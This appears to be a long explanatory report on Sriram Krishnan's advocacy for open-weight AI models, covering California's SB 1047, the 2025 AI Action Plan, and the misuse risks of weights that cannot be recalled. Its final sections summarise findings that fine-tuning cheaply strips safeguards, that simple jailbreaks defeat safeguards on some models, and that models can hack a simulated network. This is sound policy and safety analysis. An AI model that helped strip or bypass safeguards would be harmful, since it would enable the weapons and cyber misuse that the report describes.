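# Sriram Krishnan's case for open-source and open-weight AI models

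## Krishnan, open-weight models and the 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who was the White House's senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence from January 2025 until the end of June 2026. He is one of the better-known defenders of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. He and his allies repeatedly argue that such models help the United States compete with China and keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Critics mainly respond that a developer who publishes a very capable model can no longer stop people from misusing it.

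A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a partner's. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight, meaning that their weights are released. "Open-source" strictly also requires the code and enough information about the data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. Krishnan does not distinguish between the two terms ("you can say that interchangeably," he told the lawyer John Quinn in July 2026, on Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*), and few people in the 2024 dispute did either.

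The difference between open and closed models matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer and fix weaknesses after release. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot do any of this for copies that others have downloaded, and cannot recall them. Users can also train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. This may make the model better at a task such as reading contracts, but it may also remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

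Krishnan was born in Chennai and joined Microsoft in 2007, where he worked on the cloud service Windows Azure. He later built Facebook's mobile advertising network and led product teams at Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and in 2023 he took charge of its first foreign office, in London. He left at the end of 2024 for the White House, where he co-wrote the 2025 AI Action Plan.

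### What the bill required

The first big American fight over open weights came while Krishnan was still at Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

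The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million at market prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds stayed in the statute, adjusted for inflation. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a covered open model therefore had no developer's duties under the bill.

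The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

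Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The state attorney general could sue for damages and for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold.

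None of these duties mentions open weights, but several affect developers who publish weights differently from those who don't. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer", so it did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards had no such limit and extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition was oddly drafted and, read literally, covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The testing rules filled most of this gap by requiring developers to assess "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Developers planning to publish weights therefore had to consider beforehand how others might modify the model.

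### How it changed

Much of the dispute over SB 1047 involved people arguing about different versions of the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the spring draft treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after someone else fine-tuned the model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary mostly critical of the bill's opponents, concedes that the May 16 version had a real defect, which was that one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without liability ever passing to the developer who altered it. This rule was alarming for developers who publish their models' weights.

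The largest changes came on August 15. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. These are the ones that matter here:

| | Draft of early August 2024 | Text the legislature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Company's filing | Certification under penalty of perjury, sent to a new Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, sent to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
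| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Shutdown | Any covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Civil penalties for safety breaches | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or on an imminent threat to public safety |
| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3×10^25 operations | At 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

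The amendments also clarified that the original developer would not be liable if someone turned a safe model into a dangerous one and could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

### Krishnan's objections in August 2024

Krishnan discussed the bill for nearly an hour on the podcast he hosts with his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy. The episode, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, came out minutes after the Assembly vote, though they had recorded it the week before. Their guest was Martin Casado, another general partner at a16z and one of the bill's most active opponents. Krishnan said at the start that he thought the bill "quite harmful". He then spent much of the episode putting the other side's arguments to Casado, and did it fairly well, so some of what he says is not his own view.

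The objection Krishnan most clearly presented as his own was that nobody had shown any harm. He said he liked to challenge people to name something a model could do "that a college student can't do on Google". He also expected the technology to level off ("we're going to asymptote") and asked why the state should impose harmful rules in the meantime.

Krishnan's argument is about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It was a defensible description of the models of 2024, but it is a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it looks, because the bill already contained something close to the Google test. It did not count harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Krishnan's forecast has held up less well. Two years later, he told *Law, disrupted* that "we are riding this exponent" and described an Anthropic model with hacking abilities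 so serious that the government wanted time to protect power plants and water systems before others got hold of it.

His second complaint was that regulation drifts from its original purpose. He compared the bill to the *Game of Thrones* plot in which Cersei frees a religious leader for her own ends and he turns on her. His real-world example was the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He said it was meant to restrain the big social media companies but gave Europeans cookie banners and helped those companies, because only they had the lawyers to comply. The complaint has some merit, though the bill's drafters had guarded against one kind of drift by fixing the dollar thresholds in the statute, where the agency could not lower them.

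Krishnan's argument about open models in particular was that the safety plans could be used against them. Although asking everyone for a plan looks harmless on its face, he said, somebody could compare the plans a year or two later, notice that the open-source developers were "not putting in as much work", and declare their models unsafe on that basis.

Krishnan cited no clause to support this objection, but the bill contains one. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. A closed lab can include monitoring, account bans and staged access in its protocol, while a publisher of weights has far fewer measures to list. The text the California Legislature passed calls the comparison "relevant but not conclusive", and a supporter could fairly add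 that a plan with fewer protections does protect less. Still, of Krishnan's objections in the episode, this is the one the bill's text best supports.

Casado made most of the remaining case for open source. He argued that startups had always relied on software that large companies gave away, such as Android, and that vague liability would make those companies stop. He added that the bill would already have covered Meta, whose training runs cost over $100 million. But the bill's test also required 10^26 operations, and Wiener (2024) had written on July 1, in a letter to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, that no publicly released model had yet reached that threshold. Krishnan said little on this point, but he told listeners building on open-source AI that the fight "really matters".

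### Openness as a check on power

The argument from concentrated power is roughly that whoever controls a closed model decides who may use it, at what price and for what purpose. If only a handful of companies have capable models, they hold that power over everyone who builds on them. Published weights weaken this power because users with a copy can run the model without the vendor. Rules with high fixed costs strengthen it because only large companies can spread the cost of compliance.

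The firm made the clearest 2024 version of this argument in an August 2 letter to Wiener, signed by its chief legal officer. It argued that the certification rules would "increase concentration in the AI technology market", since large companies have "armies of lawyers" and startups must hire expensive outside counsel (a16z, 2024). Open-source models, it argued, lower barriers to entry and increase competition. The firm had an interest in the outcome, as the same letter mentions holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

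The record of Krishnan's own views on the subject from those years is thin. The nearest thing in the podcast is his remark that the GDPR helps big companies, but that concerns regulation, not how open weights affect the balance of power. In an interview for Forkast's *Why a16z chose London for its first non-US office*, he talked about Britain as a hub for Web3, the movement to build online services on blockchains. In a 2023 opinion column for the *New York Times*, he predicted that decentralized platforms would multiply. Both show a taste for decentralization, but they are about crypto and social networks. Even in July 2026, when Quinn asked him why open-weight models were important, he listed control, customization, cost and security. By control he meant a company's control over the model it runs, which is close to the argument about power but much narrower.

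The argument is weakest on the question of who trains the open models. Casado's history of open source is about technology that Google and Meta gave away. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill and made the same observation in a letter to Wiener that summer. She wrote that small companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies had made them available. Once a large company publishes a model, it can no longer raise the price of that model or withdraw it. But anyone else would still need $100 million to train the next one, and the large company still chooses whether there is a next one.

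SB 1047 put no duties on startups that adapted open models cheaply, and a16z's claim to the contrary rests partly on a misreading. In its letter, a16z cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as evidence that the bill's thresholds were already beginning to cover ordinary companies, but it counted the computing used to train those models from scratch. The threshold applied to computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The bill could therefore have led to concentration only indirectly, if a company such as Meta had decided that publishing its models was no longer worth the legal risk.

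### Liability for what strangers do

Open developers objected to SB 1047. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it. Lofgren thought that developers' "natural response" to the bill would be to stop releasing open models.

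The word processor is a poor comparison, since a ransom note is nowhere near a critical harm and no word processor materially helps anyone make a pathogen. A stronger objection is that reasonable care is harder to take for a developer that publishes its weights. A closed developer can detect and block misuse after release, while one that publishes must take all its care beforehand, and its built-in safeguards are easy to remove. Brookings reports that a committed person could strip them from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. If a covered model is capable enough to help with a weapon, the only reliable safeguard is therefore to keep the weights private. The developer cannot know in advance what risk a court will call unreasonable, and cannot pass the liability on to users through the license, because the bill voided such terms. A cautious company lawyer would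 advise against publishing, even without a state ban.

The August amendments do not address this argument. Wiener replied that ordinary tort law already let injured people sue the developer of any model, large or small, and that his bill was narrower because only the attorney general could bring a case under it. He also noted that the bill's oversight board included a seat for the open-source community. Brookings accepts that the bill would make open release harder wherever a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restriction was careless, but adds that this matters only to the extent that tort law does not already treat such a release as careless.

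That reduces the worry but does not remove it. Companies respond to definite threats, and a written duty enforced by the attorney general is more definite than the general law of negligence. But the models whose open release was at risk were expensive and could materially help someone kill many people or do half a billion dollars of damage. A supporter of the bill can accept the open developers' whole argument and reply that the weights of those models should stay private. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous such models would be, which the wording of SB 1047 cannot settle.

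### The veto

Newsom (2024) did not cite open source as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, when "smaller, specialized models" might prove equally or more dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

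Casado had made much the same point about size on the podcast. But Newsom sided with Wiener in rejecting the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener responded, in a post that Legal Dive quoted, that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

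### "De facto illegal"

By July 2026 Krishnan remembered the bill as much harsher. He said on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that California had "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". Without the veto, he said, open models "would have been de facto illegal", because the companies' chief executives "would have personal criminal liability for what would have happened".

The bill that Newsom vetoed imposed "no new criminal liability," as Calvin said on August 15. Its enforcement section lists civil penalties, injunctions, damages and attorney's fees, and its safety duties fall on the developer, which in practice is a company. An officer who lied to the attorney general might still have broken other laws, as with any false filing to a public agency.

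Earlier drafts did require a certification under penalty of perjury, which is probably the criminal element Krishnan had in mind. a16z warned in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator "could land a developer in jail". In its letter of August 2, the firm argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to matters as uncertain as the magnitude of possible harms, and might be prosecuted for omitting a dire outcome, however unlikely.

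Wiener called the talk of jail a scare tactic, because perjury means knowingly stating a falsehood: "Harms that result from a model are not perjury." Brookings agrees with him on the law and notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, but it also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. No draft made a chief executive a criminal "for what would have happened" after a release. Even on a16z's reading, the crime was in what an officer swore to on the form.

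The dates also count against Krishnan. The August 15 amendments removed the perjury clause about two weeks before the legislature passed the bill and more than six weeks before the veto. The clause was already gone when he recorded his own episode, in which nobody mentions criminal liability.

Some of what he said is defensible. "Across the country" is fair if Wiener was right that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters. Opponents had made a more measured version of the "de facto illegal" claim in June 2024, when the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) described an earlier draft as "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Even that overstates the effect of the final text. Developers could still have published models under the thresholds, as well as more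 expensive ones that posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that released any other model would have faced a civil suit by the attorney general, but its chief executive would not have faced prison.

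## Open models in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The debate over SB 1047 was about what American developers owed the public. Less than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill, a Chinese company gave defenders of open weights a different argument.

DeepSeek launched its chatbot app on January 10, 2025. It quickly rose to the top of Apple's American App Store, according to Stoyanovich's testimony to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025). On January 20, the company published the weights of R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at the time. Its low cost and high quality shook the consensus that the United States had a strong lead, according to Axios (*White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). The White House press secretary told reporters that the National Security Council was looking into the matter and that President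 Trump saw it as a "wake-up call". Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, wrote that the administration, like investors, had apparently not expected DeepSeek's rise.

Krishnan says he was one of the people the White House asked to explain DeepSeek's model. He told *Law, disrupted* that officials called him in a few hours before he was sworn in, so he needed a guest pass to brief them. People "all the way to the Oval Office" wanted to know why the model was doing so well and whether DeepSeek could really work so cheaply. Krishnan is the only source for this story, but it fits the public reaction that week.

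DeepSeek also weakened an old objection to open weights, that American companies would be giving their work to China. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials still worried about this in July. But China could now make good open models itself, and those would remain available even if American companies kept their weights private.

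### The strategic argument

Krishnan argues roughly that the United States is in a race with China, and that the winner will be the country whose chips, models and applications most of the world uses. He adds that many organizations choose open models to have control, adapt the model to their own work or pay less. If the best open models are Chinese, he argues, those organizations will build on Chinese technology, so America needs better ones.

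He made the case in separate remarks. In September 2025 he told a Politico conference that the world should use American technology, "not Chinese models or Chinese chips" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). In an interview for Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said that "the metric is market share". Both remarks covered the whole range of products, from chips to applications. He made the link to open models explicit in July 2026, after he had left office, when he told *Law, disrupted* that America had to find "a way to win on open weight models". David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar and Krishnan's boss, had already said much the same.

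Krishnan is mostly right about why people use open models. In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. That fits his description of companies that pay for a frontier model when a task needs one and use something cheaper for the rest. But developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and they most often named infrastructure or computing costs as the difficulty. Only 17 percent complained that the models were not good enough.

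Market share is a less reliable measure. Krishnan suggested tracking it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios said this would be difficult, particularly for Chinese technology. Open weights make counting even harder, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to report its usage.

Even with perfect data, market share combines chips and models, which can move in opposite directions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the same Axios event that selling American chips to China helps Chinese companies improve their models, so the United States may gain share in chips but lose it in models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and slow its progress. Both effects could be real, and market share alone doesn't show which is larger. It also leaves out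 capability. The Anthropic model whose hacking skills worried the government in 2026 would have been just as worrying with few users.

The larger difficulty is that an American open model adopted worldwide would give Washington less leverage than a popular closed one. A company that sells chips or rents out a closed model collects revenue and can cut customers off. With an open model, most of that power passes to the user. A bank in Brazil that downloads a model has that power whether the model came from Alibaba or Meta.

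Developers of open models can still gain influence more slowly, as users build their tools around a developer's models and wait for the next version. Users may also take on the political slant of a model's training, or a deliberately hidden flaw. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for Krishnan's former firm a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that whoever supplies the models that developers build on can shape the norms of what they build. This is plausible, but users can alter open weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States release versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed, according to the law and policy site Just Security. If that works, political slant is a fairly weak form of influence. Users' dependence on Chinese labs for the next good model is harder to fix than the slant.

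### What the Plan contains

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan's official web page lists 30 policy areas, including "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI".

The passage, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, opens with three practical reasons for open models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments often hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Academic researchers need the weights, and sometimes the training data, for rigorous experiments. The fourth reason is strategic. Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". The passage says America needs "leading open models founded on American values". It clearly alludes to China without naming it.

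The Action Plan says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". It then makes five recommendations.

The Plan's most developed recommendation on open models concerns computing power. Startups and academics who need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explained in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that getting a low price on 1,000 AI chips often requires a commitment of two or three years. The Plan proposes a financial market like those for commodities, where buyers could purchase computing time for immediate use (a spot market) or fix a price now for later use (a forward market).

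Two of the plan's recommendations concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The plan calls for agencies to get more contributions from technology companies and to set the program up to run permanently. Lambert thought this useful and largely under way already, but the program gives small amounts of computing to many people, and training a leading model takes a great deal of computing in one place. The plan also calls for the White House science office to publish a new research and development strategy. It asks the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

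These five measures are modest for the stated aim. None funds the training of a leading open model or commits the government to buying one. Lambert, who welcomed the passage, wrote that America had few open models largely because companies saw little business value in releasing them, and cheaper access to chips does not change that. The Plan's options were limited because it covered only what agencies could do with existing money and legal powers. Still, after the SB 1047 dispute, a clear federal statement that developers may publish their weights had some value to them.

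The plan's national security section is in some tension with its support for open models. According to the text in AGORA, the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including in cyberattacks and in the development of biological and nuclear weapons. The plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It also recommends that CAISI check Chinese models for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and study how widely people use them.

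The Plan does not connect these evaluations to the decision to publish a model. If CAISI found that an American model could help someone build a weapon, the developer would still be free to release the weights. Some of the Plan's other safeguards do not depend on who holds the weights, such as a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

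### Krishnan's part in writing it

The notes to the *Law, disrupted* episode credit Krishnan with having "largely developed" the Plan. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, calls him "a key architect" of it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him and Sacks in similar terms, but in relation to the administration's AI agenda as a whole.

Sacks, Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed the plan. Dean Ball, an OSTP policy adviser, named the three as authors in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* on the day of release. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that OSTP received the lead role in the administration's first days and that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process, which included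 settling disputes between agencies over the wording. The government received a little over 10,000 public comments, and agencies reviewed the parts that concerned them.

Ball's account is detailed and Krishnan's credits are not, so "largely developed" is too strong. Krishnan could still have made a real contribution. He was a senior adviser in the same office, and Ball thanked him by name on leaving in August, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The timing also allows for a contribution. Ball arrived in mid-April 2025 and says the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by the end of that month. He had done most of his research before joining, but Krishnan had by then been advising the White House on AI for three months.

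Open models also had supporters other than Krishnan. Just Security found that the Center for a New American Security and two other policy organizations had urged American leadership in open models in their comments on the Plan. JD Vance had supported open-source AI as a senator. It is fair to call Krishnan a contributor to the Plan and one of its most visible defenders, without crediting him with the passage on open models.

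### Biden's policy on open weights

Krishnan describes the Plan as a break with the Biden administration's approach. He told *Law, disrupted* that the earlier approach "purely focused on existential risks" and made it very difficult for allies to get American technology.

The description is wrong about open models. President Biden's 2023 executive order did warn that people could remove the safeguards from published weights, and it asked the Commerce Department for recommendations. NTIA delivered them on July 30, 2024, a month before the California legislature passed SB 1047. O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that NTIA found "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restricting models with widely available weights. The agency's head told him the report showed "real benefits in the openness of these technologies".

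Ramaswamy and Perault have good reason to share Krishnan's view of Biden, but they give a quite different account. They credit the report with judging open models by their marginal risk, and they quote its finding that such models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". This is a more direct statement of the argument from concentrated power than any in the Plan's passage on open models. They add that the Biden administration, in its last days, exempted open weights from its new AI export rule because it judged that the benefits currently outweighed the risks.

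Krishnan's argument about allies is stronger. He recalled ambassadors at a Paris summit in February 2025 who were angry that their countries could not buy what "a teenager in America can get access to". He attributed the problem to the executive order that Trump rescinded in his first days, but the limits that angered allies were in separate export rules on chips.

The two administrations did differ on what should happen if open models became dangerous. NTIA advised the government to keep monitoring them and to be "prepared to act if heightened risks emerge". The Plan kept the monitoring, through CAISI, but dropped the idea of restricting weights later and added active promotion of open models. Ramaswamy and Perault think the earlier threat of restrictions discouraged American companies from publishing open models and so helped China take the lead. The threat may have played some part, but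 the simpler explanation is that a company can charge for every query to a closed model, as Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* pointed out in July 2026, while the income from an open one is much less certain.

### What followed

There is little evidence that agencies carried out the five recommendations. By April 2026, according to Ramaswamy and Perault, the National Science Foundation had partnered with Nvidia and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to fund models for science, which goes further than anything in the open-model passage. But Ramaswamy and Perault were still asking Washington for affordable computing for startups and researchers, which suggests that the market the Plan envisaged had not provided it. The five recommendations also had no deadlines, and Ball had told Statecraft that the parts of executive orders that get done are the ones with deadlines.

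The recommendation on evaluating frontier models did lead to agreements with AI companies, and Krishnan's role in these is easier to document. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that in May 2026 he was on the team that helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to give the government early access to their models for testing. For an open model, such a test would be the government's last chance to raise a concern before anyone can download the weights.

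American companies did publish more open models, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the Plan. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, two weeks after the Plan came out, so it must have decided to do so earlier. Nvidia continued its Nemotron series. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model in July 2026. That month, Krishnan said American open models were "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead".

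By December that was still about right. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, a model with roughly a trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put it at about 38 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index and called it the best American open-weight model "in a while". Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored in the low 40s. GLM 5.3, an older Chinese model, was perhaps in the low 30s, about level with Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, previously the best American open model. By these approximate figures, given in conversation, the best American open model was within a few points of the best Chinese one.

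The Chinese lead is much larger in adoption. The closest data to the token count Krishnan wanted comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month, DeepSeek replaced Google as the service's most requested developer. Ramaswamy and Perault counted more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by January.

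Download counts and OpenRouter's figures both overstate open models' share of use. One user can download a model many times, and OpenRouter's figures omit large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramaswamy and Perault cite a study by a16z and OpenRouter as showing that Chinese open models reached 30 percent of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, but the study measured only OpenRouter's traffic. When Quinn asked whether America was really ahead, Krishnan asked in reply which models Quinn used every day. The answer was Claude and OpenAI's models, which are closed. The statistics do not show who leads the whole market, but among open models the Chinese lead in use is too large for these flaws to explain.

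It is also unlikely to disappear if American labs stop Chinese companies from training on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. A 2026 Brookings commentary argues that copying can't explain how close the best Chinese models now are to the best American ones, and credits the talent and money going into Chinese labs.

Amazon's reasons for releasing Ergo support Krishnan's account of demand. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model that they could control and worried about depending on China. Amazon and Nvidia also make AI chips, so they can profit from a model they give away. Amazon did, however, publish Ergo under a revenue-sharing license that limits acceptable use, an arrangement that is becoming more common. Lambert does not yet know whether such licenses earn the companies enough to keep them releasing open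 models.

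## The safety case against releasing weights that cannot be recalled

A license like Ergo's can restrain a company that has something to lose in court, but it does little to deter a criminal. In *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, Glenn wants American labs to release weights under such licenses, but he concedes that a contract can't stop a determined recipient from copying the files.

The safety case against open weights starts from the fact that developers cannot recall a model once they release its weights, and also lose the ability to monitor its use, fix it or enforce safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does some of its safety research on open weights and acknowledges their benefits, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the open release of a dangerously capable model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

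A developer can recall a closed model completely, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). This was a blunt measure, but nobody can turn off weights that strangers have already downloaded.

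### Marginal risk

The inability to recall released weights matters only if the model can do much harm. The case against a particular release therefore depends on how much harm it adds, which is the marginal-risk test that both Krishnan and the Commerce Department applied in 2024.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Glenn would compare a new model with the best one already public and count everything else an attacker needs, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. This is sensible for a single release, but ten releases in a row could each add a little risk and together add a lot, without any developer failing the test. The first open model to reach a dangerous level also carries most of the marginal risk, while an equally capable one released a month later carries very little. An American developer can fairly point out that a Chinese company has already published an equally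 good model, but that argument does not justify being the first to release one.

An open model would add little risk if anyone could get an equally capable closed model to help with an attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues wrote the analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Claude may not be typical of closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals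 across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least fix those weaknesses for every user at once.

### The evidence on biological weapons

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss slightly extended what open models could do, but not substantially. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it was right to test versions altered as an attacker might alter them, because anyone can change open weights.

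In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that survives release. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted learning the missing material even when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of it, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. They were also small by the standards of 2026. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because writing good software requires much of the same knowledge as breaking it.

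*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help makes a difference in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

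This is the best evidence for Krishnan's side on biology, and it agrees with a 2024 RAND exercise, cited by Glenn, that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate of its success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices also used models from mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models of 2026 have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in general capability, so today's open models are well ahead of the ones used in the trial.

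According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several closed developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. A closed developer can start with strict safeguards and relax them if the fear proves exaggerated. A developer that publishes weights has to decide before anyone has seen how people use the model, and cannot recall the weights if that decision was wrong.

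### How far open models trail in hacking

The evidence of dangerous capability is stronger for hacking. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need a decade of experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. Together with the earlier result, this puts open models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less, since it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated network had no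 defenders. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

Claude Mythos Preview can be used to check the gap. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack) from start to finish on its own. Adding the gap of four to seven months gives a date between August and November.

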